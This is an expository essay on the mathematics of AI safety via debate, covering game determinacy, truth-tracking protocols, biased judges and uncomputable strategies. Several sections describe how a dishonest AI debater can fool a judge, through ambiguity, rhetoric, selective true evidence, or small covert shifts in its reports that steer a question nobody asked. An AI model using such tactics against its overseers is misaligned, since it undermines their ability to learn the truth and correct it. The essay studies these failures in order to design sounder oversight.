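The second premise allows conditions about rounds. It doesn't allow conditions about infinite objects, such as "there is an endless chain of reasons".

Suppose Bob spends an endless debate building a case. He can support any claim with further claims, and those with others, with no limit on how many support each one. Alice wins if his case contains an infinite regress, meaning an endless chain of claims in which each rests on the next. There can be uncountably many possible chains, so the condition that such a chain exists is not a countable union over rounds. This alone does not rule out some other Borel description of the condition, but Leach proves that the set of trees with an infinite path is not Borel.

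Rules of this kind are called *analytic*. A set A of transcripts is analytic if there is a Borel set B such that a transcript x is in A exactly when (x, y) is in B for some infinite sequence y. In the example, y is the chain.

Capping the number of supports per claim removes the difficulty here too. If each claim may have at most ten supports, König's lemma implies that Bob's case contains an infinite regress exactly when it has claims at every depth. Alice then wins if, for every depth, Bob makes a claim at that depth in some round, which is a Π₂ condition.

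A few years before he proved Borel determinacy, Martin proved that all analytic games are determined, but he had to assume that a measurable cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that its existence cannot be proved from the standard axioms, ZFC, if they are consistent. Every Borel set is analytic, so this earlier theorem already implied Borel determinacy. The 1975 proof was an advance because it used only ZFC, as *Determinacy and Large Cardinals* explains. Leo Harrington showed in 1978 that analytic determinacy cannot be proved without some assumption beyond ZFC.

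These results are about analytic games as a class, so a particular analytic debate can still be easy to settle. For example, Bob can win the debate about regress by making one claim and never supporting it, unless the rules force him to go on.

Under some rules beyond the analytic sets, neither debater has a winning strategy. The usual construction, which Khomskii presents, uses the axiom of choice to arrange all strategies in a transfinite list, then assigns each strategy a transcript that defeats it. There are as many strategies as transcripts, and each strategy is consistent with that same number of transcripts, so an unused one is always available. The construction works even if each statement is a single bit, so capping the length of statements does not prevent it.

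Another construction gives a rule that is easier to picture. Alice and Bob take turns adding one or more bits to a sequence, and changing any single bit of the finished sequence changes the winner. The construction groups together infinite sequences that differ in only finitely many places, and uses the axiom of choice to pick one representative from each group. Alice wins if the finished sequence differs from its group's representative in an even number of places.

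Suppose Alice had a winning strategy and followed it in two debates running side by side. After her opening statement, Bob says 0 in the first debate, and she answers with a string u. In the second debate, Bob says 1 followed by u, and she answers with a string v. Bob then says v in the first debate, repeats her answer in the second, and keeps copying her answers from one debate to the other. The two finished sequences are identical except for the one bit that Bob chose differently, so they have different winners. This is a contradiction, because Alice followed a winning strategy in both. The same argument, with Alice doing the copying, shows that Bob has no winning strategy either.

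Leach proves directly that no rule with this property is Borel. Such a rule is not a practical problem for debate, because the axiom of choice guarantees that a set of representatives exists without describing one, so nobody could tell a judge how to apply the rule. According to Larson, Gale and Stewart had already noticed that their own undetermined game had no definition, and they asked whether every game with a suitably definable rule is determined.

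### Ties and uncertain verdicts

Suppose a debater wins if the judge eventually settles on them for good, and the debate is a tie if the judge keeps switching between Alice and Bob. Khomskii handles ties in chess by defining two games, one in which a tie counts as a win for White and one in which it counts as a win for Black. The same method works for endless debates. If ties go to Bob, Alice wins only if the judge settles on her, which is the third rule in the table. If ties go to Alice, she wins as long as the judge favours her infinitely often, which is the fourth rule.

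Wolfe's theorem covers both games, so, as in fixed-length debates that allow ties, either one debater can guarantee a win or each can guarantee at least a tie. In the second case, the judge switches sides forever if both play perfectly. Irving and colleagues treated endless switching as a sign that the method had failed, but it can also result from perfect play.

A verdict may also be a probability. Let f(x) be the probability that the judge favours Alice after transcript x, and choose a threshold t. Alice wins the threshold game if f(x) ≥ t. If this rule is Borel for every t, then by Martin's theorem one of the debaters has a winning strategy at each threshold. Raising t can only make the game harder for Alice. There is therefore a number v, which game theorists call the *value* of the game, such that Alice can win at every threshold below v and Bob can win at every threshold above it.

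If the value is 0.6, for any small margin ε Alice has a strategy that makes the judge favour her with probability at least 0.6 − ε, whatever Bob says, and Bob has one that keeps that probability below 0.6 + ε, whatever Alice says. Neither needs to randomise. The value describes how the judge responds to the best arguments on each side, not the probability that Alice's answer is true.

Alice may have no strategy that achieves the value exactly. Suppose she names a whole number n ≥ 1 and the judge then favours her with probability 0.6 − 1/(10n). The value is 0.6, but every number she can name gives her a lower probability. This cannot happen in a debate of fixed length with finitely many options, because backward induction finds the best guarantee and a strategy that achieves it.

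The threshold argument is also useful outside debate. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* studies how erratic an unknown system can be while a controller can still keep it stable. By Martin's theorem, either the controller or the adversary has a winning strategy for each degree of erratic behaviour. More erratic behaviour only helps the adversary, so a single critical value separates the systems a controller can stabilise from those it cannot.

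### Statements made at the same time

In the rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on, both debaters write their arguments at the same time, because the researchers were concerned that whoever spoke first or last would have an advantage. But with simultaneous moves, there may be no winning strategy for either side, as in Matching Pennies. Either player of that game can still win half the time by tossing a coin, whatever the other does, so the game has a value of 1/2.

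For games with simultaneous moves, game theorists use "determined" in a weaker sense. Blackwell's *Games with Infinitely Many Moves and Slightly Imperfect Information* (1996) calls a game determined if there is a number v such that, for every ε > 0, one player has a random strategy that guarantees a win with probability at least v − ε, and the other has one that keeps this probability to at most v + ε. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives such a number, called the game's value, if the verdict depends on finitely many rounds and each player has finitely many options in each round. The rules of Barnes and colleagues limit the number of rounds and the length of statements, so their simultaneous arguments alone would not prevent a value from existing.

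Endless debates with simultaneous statements are called *Blackwell games*. Blackwell proved in 1969 that they have a value under Π₂ rules and conjectured the same for all Borel rules. Martin proved the conjecture in *The determinacy of Blackwell games* (1998) by reducing it to his 1975 theorem. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) notes that the result also covers payoffs other than a win or a loss, if they are bounded and Borel.

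Maitra and Sudderth, in *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*, explain the reduction. For each number v they define an auxiliary game in which the players move in turn:

1. Alice writes a number between 0 and 1 next to every possible pair of simultaneous statements. Each number is a promise about how well she can do after that pair. The promises must be high enough that a one-round game with these numbers as payoffs has a value of at least v.
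2. Bob picks one of the pairs, and the debate continues as if the debaters had made those two statements.
3. Alice writes new promises for the next round. The one-round game must now be worth at least as much as the promise on the pair that Bob picked.
4. They continue in this way forever. Alice wins if her payoff from the resulting transcript is at least the lower limit of the promises on the pairs that Bob picked.

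Alice wants to promise little, but the rules set a minimum that rises with v. In Matching Pennies with v = 0.5, she can promise 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't, and keep both promises. With v = 0.6, if she promises 1 for a match, she must promise at least 0.2 for a mismatch. Bob then picks a mismatch, where she gets 0, so she loses.

The auxiliary game has alternating moves and a Borel rule, so for each v one player has a winning strategy. The v at which the winning player changes is the value of the original debate. Alice can guarantee this value, to within any small margin, by taking the promises from a winning strategy in the auxiliary game and randomising optimally for the one-round game in each round. Her expected promise then never falls. Maitra and Sudderth point out that the proof doesn't show how to find the value. Their version allows chance events between rounds, so it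 covers a judge who picks questions at random during the debate.

The 1998 theorem requires finitely many options in each round, but the 1975 theorem does not. *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (2022) illustrates this with Wald's game, in which two players each name a natural number and the first wins if hers is at least as large. A debate has the same structure if both sides submit one written brief of any length and the judge favours the longer, with ties going to Alice. However Alice randomises the length of her brief, Bob can make her chance of winning as small as he likes by writing a long enough one. Alice can do the same to Bob. Neither side can therefore guarantee any positive probability of winning, so the debate has no value, even though it ends after one exchange. If length is capped, Alice wins by writing a brief of the maximum length.

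### Statements that stay hidden

Debaters who speak simultaneously learn each other's statements one step late. In other formats, a statement may stay hidden for longer, or forever. *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (Shmaya, 2009) proves that a game still has a value if each move eventually becomes known to the opponent. The theorem assumes a Borel rule, finitely many options, and players who never forget what they have done or learned.

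One of Shmaya's examples translates into a debate in which each debater either holds firm or concedes at each turn, and only each debater's first concession counts. Alice wins if she concedes and Bob does not concede later. If Bob hears about her concession, even after a long delay, he can wait until then to concede, so he always wins and the value is 0.

If neither debater ever learns whether the other has conceded, the game has no value. Each debater has only two options per turn, but choosing when to concede amounts to naming a number, as in Wald's game. If Alice sees Bob's moves but he doesn't see hers, she can guarantee a probability of winning of 1/2, but Bob still cannot keep that probability below any number less than 1.

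Hidden information is also part of the *cross-examination* that Barnes and colleagues added to their debates. They found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. Cross-examination counters this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making an earlier statement. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without access to what its side has said since, and copies cannot communicate with each other. A dishonest debater therefore must settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. With perfect play, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

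Cross-examination violates the assumptions of both Martin's and Shmaya's theorems. If all of a side's copies count as one player, that player forgets, because a copy that answers late in the debate has less information than the side had a few turns earlier.

The debates of Barnes and colleagues are finite, so each side has only finitely many deterministic strategies. If each side can pick one of these at random for all its copies to follow, the minimax theorem guarantees that the debate has a value. It may not have one if each copy has to randomise separately.

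Suppose two copies of Alice each say "heads" or "tails" in separate rooms while Bob secretly guesses a word. Alice wins if her copies agree and Bob guessed the other word. If the copies can share one coin toss, Alice wins half the time, and Bob can hold her to that by guessing at random. If each copy tosses its own coin, they agree only half the time, and Alice wins a quarter of the time. No other pair of separate random choices guarantees her more. Bob cannot hold her below 1/2, because however he randomizes, both copies can say the word he guesses less often. The 1/4 that Alice can guarantee is less than the 1/2 that Bob can hold her to, so the game has no value. *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* notes that the same kind of gap arises in games with three or more players.

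Copies of a language model are in this position if the software samples their answers independently. If all the copies received the same random numbers before the debate, they could coordinate, and the minimax theorem would apply again.

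## Which debater has the winning strategy

Zermelo's and Martin's theorems prove that one debater can force a win, but not which one. It may be the debater who defends a false answer. Suppose a debate has four statements, Bob speaks last, and the judge sides with whoever made the last objection that nobody answered. Bob can end every debate by saying "That doesn't follow", and Alice has no turn left to answer him, so he has a winning strategy on every question, even those where Alice is right.

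The same problem affects any verdict rule that does not depend on the question. If W is the same set of transcripts for every question, the same debater can win every time, and the true answer wins only when that debater happens to be defending it.

### What truth-tracking requires

Take a class of yes-or-no questions, and let Alice defend "yes" and Bob "no". A protocol is *truth-tracking* for this class if it meets two conditions:

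1. *Completeness*: whenever the true answer is "yes", Alice has a winning strategy.
2. *Soundness*: whenever the true answer is "no", Bob has a winning strategy.

Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A protocol is complete if the judge always rules for Alice, and sound if the judge always rules for Bob.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a version for judges whose verdicts involve chance. When the answer is "yes", Alice must be able to win with probability at least c, which is above one half. When the answer is "no", Bob must be able to keep her probability of winning to at most s, which is below one half. Both guarantees must hold against opponents with unlimited computing power. If c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins.

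Determinacy makes soundness easier to prove. In a determined debate, one of the two debaters has a winning strategy, so if we show that Alice has none when her answer is false, Bob must have one, even if we can't describe it. Martin's theorem justifies this inference for endless debates with a Borel verdict rule. The inference fails in games like Matching Pennies, where neither side can force a win.

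*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a weaker standard than truth-tracking. It counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only their own. The false side can therefore win on a small share of questions, whereas truth-tracking allows no exceptions within the class.

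### The theorem about PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can be truth-tracking for every problem in PSPACE. Let H be a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the question q and all the statements, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. For each problem in PSPACE, there is a judge H and a number of statements n, polynomial in the length of q, such that the true answer is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

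The formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, so the protocol is complete. If the true answer is "no", Alice has no winning strategy, so Bob has one by Zermelo's theorem, and the protocol is also sound.

Their proof is two sentences long, because a textbook theorem already shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form. Li and colleagues trace the idea of unlimited debaters before a polynomial-time judge to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

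A debate about a computer program shows why the form is general enough. A program with m bits of memory can run for about 2ᵐ steps before it repeats itself, which is too long for the judge to follow. If Alice claims that the program outputs "yes", she must state its memory contents halfway through the run. Bob then disputes either the first half or the second, and Alice states the contents at the middle of that half. After about m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is true, she can report the real contents every time, leaving Bob nothing false to dispute. Otherwise, at least one half is false whatever she reports, and Bob can always choose that half.

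The theorem applies to a judge chosen to suit the problem, not to every polynomial-time judge. A judge that can only test whether numbers are prime cannot help decide a debate about chess. Bob wins every debate if the judge is an algorithm that always outputs 0, even though that algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Debates of polynomial length before a fixed polynomial-time judge always settle which questions Alice can win with that judge. This problem is in PSPACE, but it may not be the one anyone wanted to solve. When the judge is a person, the debate's designers can write instructions and select or train judges, but they can't pick an arbitrary H.

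### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are below some limit. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round she must give separate counts for the two halves of the disputed range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute next.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
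|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put her error elsewhere, but she couldn't have avoided making one. Her two counts must add up to the count she is defending, or the judge rules against her at once, and two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob could not have won.

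The judge only has to check four additions and test one number. Each additional round doubles the range the debate can cover, so about 330 rounds are enough for all numbers of up to 100 digits.

Bob still has to dispute the half with the false count. If he had disputed 0–7 in the first round, Alice could have defended her true count of four and won with a false total. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem relies on Bob being able to tell which part is false, and that this may take far more computation than Alice needed to produce the parts. The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

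Halving can also fail when the disputed process involves chance. Suppose Alice claims that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin typically all come up heads. Whichever toss Bob disputes, the judge sees a coin that landed heads, which is plausible. Alice can win with a false answer because only the whole sequence is improbable, not any single toss. Irving and colleagues note that fixing the random numbers as part of the question would restore the guarantee in theory, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They leave open how to design a natural protocol for such questions.

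### Lying and refuting lies

In the prime-counting debate, the rules make refutation easy because one false total forces Alice to make another false claim in every round, until she makes one that the judge can test. The central claim of the 2018 paper is that something similar happens in ordinary argument before a human judge, where it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a game. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about which it shows. The judge can't see the picture, but each player may reveal one pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the honest player says that a certain small rectangle contains its green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and the liar has to invent an explanation for that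 too. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game. They left formal experiments to later work, and they acknowledge that success with cats and dogs is weak evidence that debate would work for complex moral questions.

The judge in this game understands every statement, but in a debate about an advanced mathematical proof, the last disputed step may contain terms the judge has never seen. The judge can still check whether a conclusion follows from premises that both debaters accept, as in "all blorps are green, this is a blorp, so this is green". Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, because a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't.

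Human judges may also resist the game's rule for deciding who wins. For a short debate to stand in for a large tree of arguments, refuting one of the opponent's points has to be enough to win. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, a judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one. When a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only overconfident claims. But people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

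The PSPACE theorem proves that suitable judges exist. Only experiments can settle whether people are good enough judges, and on which questions.

### When true statements favour the false answer

A debater can win with a false answer even if both debaters make only true statements. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this mathematically. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth promoting* if optimal play always leads to an answer with no error. In their simplest model, *feature debate*, a world is a list of features and the question is about some function of those features. Each debater reveals the true value of one feature per turn, for N turns. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly on each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is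 closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth promoting, because either debater has enough turns to reveal them all. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be as large as possible.

Suppose a ship is safe only if all ten of its critical parts are sound. All ten are sound, but the judge starts by giving each part an independent 1 in 2 chance of being so. Alice says the ship is safe, Bob says it isn't, and each has five turns. Alice uses hers to show that five parts are sound, while Bob talks about the paint, which is irrelevant to safety. The judge now thinks the ship has a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, which is much closer to Bob's answer. Kovařík and Carey call such questions *unfair*, because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

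Other questions make debates unstable. If the answer depends on whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even, each newly revealed fault reverses it. A judge who expects no more faults will be confident after every statement, yet change sides after every new fault. A third kind of question lets a debater stall. Bob reveals an unlikely problem, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. In a harsher version, she needs several turns to answer each problem Bob reveals.

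Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of speakers. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from truth promoting. But the test can miss unfair questions. For example, in the debate about the ship, the judge's final estimate is 1 in 32 whoever speaks first.

They obtain more detailed results when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. Each debater's best strategy is then to present their strongest evidence. Suppose the odds start even, Alice has twenty facts that each double the odds in her favour, and Bob has three that each divide them by sixteen. All the evidence together favours Alice by 256 to 1. But if each debater has only three turns, Alice multiplies the odds by 8 and Bob divides them by 4,096, so the judge favours Bob by 512 to 1. If Bob can fill his remaining turns with irrelevant facts, Alice draws level after twelve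 turns each and is ahead from the thirteenth. A turn limit can therefore decide which side has the winning strategy, and it favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong points.

### Biased judges

The judge in feature debate has no prejudices, but a human judge may. Irving and colleagues consider a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. People tend to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion (belief bias), and Bob may have no argument that overcomes this.

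In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can also sway a judge. They had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions, and rewrote one side's arguments to include fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early framing of the case. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

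This shows that people respond to more than the evidence. It doesn't show that a manipulative liar has a winning strategy, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's statements unchanged, which gave the opponent no chance to point out the fallacy. They also kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge and moved none the other way, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller.

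Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate can overcome mistaken beliefs. They chose scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while discussion with a single AI adviser, who argued for one assigned answer, brought no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant.

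More than four in ten human verdicts were still wrong after the debates. That error rate might have been lower with a better honest debater or higher with a better liar. The experiment measured how two copies of one model performed, which is weaker evidence about whether debate leads judges to the truth than a result for optimal play would be.

Truth may also have less of an advantage among people who have no idea of the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) estimates that persuaders arguing for the truth were only about 1 percentage point more effective when listeners were 50 per cent confident in their initial view, but about 17 points more effective when listeners were 90 per cent confident. Almost all of the difference arose because listeners who were initially right were harder to dissuade when they were more confident. In *AI Debate Aids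 Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which studied claims about COVID-19, debate most helped judges who already held mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent. This is a worry because debate is meant to help with questions that judges can't answer themselves.

Irving and colleagues list several possible remedies, including better instructions, training for judges, asking only questions that people judge well, and taking a majority vote. If five judges decide independently, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time when each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent of the time when each is right 40 per cent of the time. Voting therefore can't correct a bias that most judges share. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, a vote weighted by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no form of group judgement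 significantly helped the AI judges.

Another reply changes the rules so that the truthful side can win even if the judge makes some errors. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, Alice defends a claim and Bob may change the human answers to a small fraction ε of possible questions. Suppose people answer at most a fraction ε of them wrongly, and that the debate would reach the truth if they made no errors. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can correct every human error and then win as he would before a perfect judge.

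This weakens completeness, because Alice can now win with a true claim only if her argument survives whatever Bob rewrites. If her case needs a majority of 100 equally weighted answers and Bob may change ten of them, she must start with 61 in her favour. A more serious problem, raised in a comment on the post, is that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could rewrite the answers to all of them. The protocol also has to specify which questions count towards ε, because people might make few errors on ordinary questions and many on the strange ones that trained debaters would ask.

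Measuring ε is difficult too, because nobody knows the correct answers to the hardest questions. The post's author replies that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Failing that, one could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly. This would make the protocol as cautious as it can be while still being useful, but wouldn't show that people's errors stay within the limit.

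### More than one way to win

If the truthful side has a winning strategy, it may have several. In the prime-counting debate, Alice could have split her false total of seven into six and one. Both counts would be wrong, and Bob could win by disputing either. A debate in ordinary language usually leaves far more choice.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how a debater could use this freedom. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can prove this with many pieces of evidence. If she also wants the judge to blame the owners for neglecting maintenance, she can choose evidence that suggests neglect. Every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, but she has also influenced the judge on a question that nobody asked and Bob had no reason to contest.

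They measure this effect in a debate about a computation that involves chance. In each round, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1. Bob can challenge her report, and the judge then takes samples and rules against her if the report is off by at least 1/(4d). The number d is larger for computations in which small errors have larger effects. Alice also knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. She shifts all her reports up by a small amount Δ if the answer is "yes" and down by Δ if it is "no".

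If Δ is below 1/(16d) and Bob plays honestly, Alice's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs "yes", even with the shift. But over T rounds, the information that the transcript gives about the unrelated question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of what there was to learn. Alice can therefore halve the shift without weakening this guarantee if the debate is four times as long.

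Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average error over the last W rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a constant shift remains. When the claim is true, Alice's chance of winning is at least 3/5 if she reports without a shift, but at most 1/150 if her shift is 1/(d√W) or more. W has to exceed 256 before this guarantee covers any shifts below 1/(16d), and a longer window means more work for the judge.

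## Winning strategies that no program can follow

A debater can have a winning strategy that no computer program can carry out. This can happen to the debater defending the truth, even in a three-statement debate where the judge only has to run a program and count its steps.

### A debate about halting

Bob first names a computer program p. Alice replies either "it halts at step t", for some number t of her choice, or "it never halts". If she names a step t, the judge runs p up to that step, and she wins if p halts at exactly step t. If she says that p never halts, Bob names a step s, the judge runs p up to step s, and Alice wins if p is still running.

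Alice has a winning strategy, which is to tell the truth. If p halts, she names the step at which it halts. If p never halts, it will still be running at whatever step Bob names.

Any winning strategy for Alice solves the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program halts. If she says that a program p halts at step t when it never halts, the judge finds it still running at step t. If she says that p never halts when it does, Bob names the step where it halts. So she has to be right about every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem, so none of Alice's winning strategies is computable.

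Turing's argument also gives Bob a way to win if Alice's replies come from a program that he has read. He writes a program p that works out what Alice's program will reply when he names p. This is possible because a program can contain a copy of its own text. If the reply is "it never halts", p halts. If the reply is "it halts at step t", p goes into an endless loop. Alice is wrong in both cases, and if she said that p never halts, Bob can run p until it halts and name that step.

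Now suppose that both debaters may use only computable strategies, and that a strategy counts as winning if it beats all of the opponent's computable strategies. Alice has no winning strategy, because Bob can beat any program she uses. Bob has no winning strategy either, because any strategy of his opens with a particular program p, and one of Alice's computable strategies gives the right reply to p. If p halts at step 5,000, the strategy "always say that it halts at step 5,000" beats him. So the debate is determined, as Zermelo's theorem guarantees, but it is no longer determined if we allow only computable strategies.

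The difficulty is in answering every question with one program. For any finite list of questions, Alice's program can contain the right replies. If Bob can only name programs of up to 1,000 characters, let T be the number of steps taken by the longest-running one that halts. A program with the number T written into it can run any p for T steps and then reply correctly. This proves that Alice has a computable winning strategy under the limit, but it doesn't give the value of T. As the limit rises, T grows faster than any computable function, since a computable upper bound on T for every limit would solve the halting problem.

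Tossing coins doesn't help Alice either. If a randomised program gave the correct answer for each p with probability above one half, an ordinary program could work through the possible coin tosses until those leading to one answer had a total probability above one half. That answer would have to be correct, so the ordinary program would solve the halting problem.

In other games the winning strategy is trivial, but no program can determine who has it. *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives an example with a single move. The rules fix a program p, Alice names a number t, and she wins if p halts within t steps. If p halts, she wins by naming a large enough number. If it doesn't, Bob wins whatever number she names. A program that could determine who wins for every p would solve the halting problem.

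### One claim that no program can defend

In 1957, Michael Rabin found a game where hard-coding an answer doesn't help, because the difficulty arises within a single question. Alice picks a whole number i, Bob picks j, and then Alice picks k. She wins if g(k) = i + j, where g is a fixed function that a program can compute. Reviewing Rabin's paper, Suppes (1958) called the result intuitively surprising, since classical theorems easily imply that one player has a winning strategy.

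Let S be the set of values of g. Bob wins if i + j lies outside S, because no k then satisfies g(k) = i + j. If i + j is in S, Alice can find such a k by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Rabin chose g so that S is a *simple* set. This means that infinitely many numbers lie outside S, but any program that lists infinitely many different numbers lists at least one member of S.

Emil Post proved in 1944 that simple sets exist. One way to build such a set is to number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and run them side by side. For each n, we put into S the first number above 2ⁿ that program n prints, if it ever prints one. A program that prints infinitely many different numbers must eventually print one above 2ⁿ, so it prints a member of S. Most numbers stay outside S. Only programs 0 to n − 1 can add numbers up to 2ⁿ, and each adds at most one, so S contains at most n numbers in that range.

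Bob therefore has a winning strategy. For every i, some number t ≥ i lies outside S, so he can win by saying t − i. But no program can compute a winning reply to every i. If a program gave a winning reply f(i) to each i, another program could print the totals 0 + f(0), 1 + f(1), 2 + f(2) and so on. No program can print infinitely many different numbers outside S, but this one would, because every total lies outside S and the total for i is at least i.

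We can read this game as a debate about one claim, which Bob defends: for every number i, some number at or above i lies outside S. The claim is true, and the construction of S proves it in a few lines that a judge could check. But the rules don't let Bob present this proof. He has to produce an example for each i, and no program can always do that. So if a debate requires examples, a true claim with a short proof may still be impossible for a program to defend.

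Randomness helps Bob. Suppose Alice says a number up to 1,000. If Bob picks the total at random between her number and 2³⁰, he has more than a billion choices, and at most 30 of them are in the set S built above, so he loses with probability less than 3 in 100 million. For larger numbers he can use a larger range. A program that can use random numbers can therefore win almost every time, although every deterministic program loses to some opening.

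Rabin also proved that if Bob uses the same computable strategy in a series of games, Alice can discover how to beat it after finitely many games. For example, she can open successive games with 0, 1, 2, … and note the total each time, while computing more and more values of g. Eventually some value g(k) equals a total she has noted. She then repeats the opening that led to that total and says k.

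J. P. Jones showed that the judge in such a game needs only ordinary arithmetic. The players take turns choosing whole numbers for the variables of a fixed polynomial, and whoever moves last wins if the result is zero. In *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games* (1991), Jones cites his earlier proof that in some games of this kind with only six moves, neither player has a computable winning strategy. Sadovnikov prints an explicit example with 26 variables that Jones published in 1982. The player who moves last in that game has a winning strategy, but no computable one.

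Sadovnikov also describes a much smaller game. Bob chooses x, Alice chooses a, and Bob then chooses y and z. Bob wins if (x + a)² + 1 = (y + 2)(z + 2). If there are infinitely many primes of the form k² + 1, Alice can always choose a so that the left side is prime, so Bob cannot split it into two factors of at least 2. If there are only finitely many, Bob can choose an x so large that the left side is never prime, and then factor it. Either way, the winner's strategy is a simple program, but nobody knew which player would win when Sadovnikov was writing.

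### What a computable judge can settle

*Complexity of winning strategies* (Blass, 1972) shows that when the judge is a program that always stops, a winning strategy may have to go beyond what programs can compute, as far as the hyperarithmetical sets but no further. Statements in these debates can have any length, and there need not be a common limit on their number.

We define these sets by starting with the questions that programs can answer unaided and adding oracles. An *oracle* is a black box that correctly answers every question of one kind. Level 1 contains the questions a program can answer with an oracle for the halting problem. Programs with this oracle cannot solve their own halting problem, and an oracle for that problem gives level 2. Whether an ordinary program halts on every input is a question at level 2. Logicians call the sets at finite levels *arithmetical*.

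Level ω follows the finite levels, and its oracle combines all of theirs. Level ω + 1 comes next, and the levels continue through all the ordinals that a program can describe. A program describes an ordinal if it can compute which of any two elements comes first in an ordering of that length. A set of whole numbers is *hyperarithmetical* if it appears at at least one of these levels.

A debate about arithmetic already goes beyond the finite levels. Bob names a sentence about whole numbers, and Alice says whether it is true or false. They then work through its quantifiers from left to right. Whoever claims the sentence is true picks the number at each "there is a number", and the other debater picks it at each "for every number". After the last quantifier, the judge checks a plain statement about particular numbers. For example, if Alice says every whole number is the sum of four squares,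 Bob might pick 23, and she would answer with 9 + 9 + 4 + 1.

Alice wins this debate if she answers truthfully and picks the right numbers. If she answers wrongly, Bob can win, so any winning strategy for her gives the correct answer for every sentence of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that the set of true sentences is not arithmetical. It is hyperarithmetical, because it appears at level ω.

Blass's membership debate does the same for every hyperarithmetical set A. It relies on a theorem of Stephen Kleene, which can be stated using trees. A set A is hyperarithmetical exactly when some program describes a yes-tree and a no-tree for each number n, such that only the yes-tree has an endless path if n is in A, and only the no-tree has one if n is not.

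Bob names a number n, and Alice says whether it is in A. If she says yes, she climbs the yes-tree and Bob climbs the no-tree. If she says no, they swap trees. They take turns extending their paths by one step, and the first one who cannot continue loses. The judge only has to check that each step is in the right tree and continues the debater's path. Blass's version uses descending sequences in an ordering instead of paths, but the reasoning is the same.

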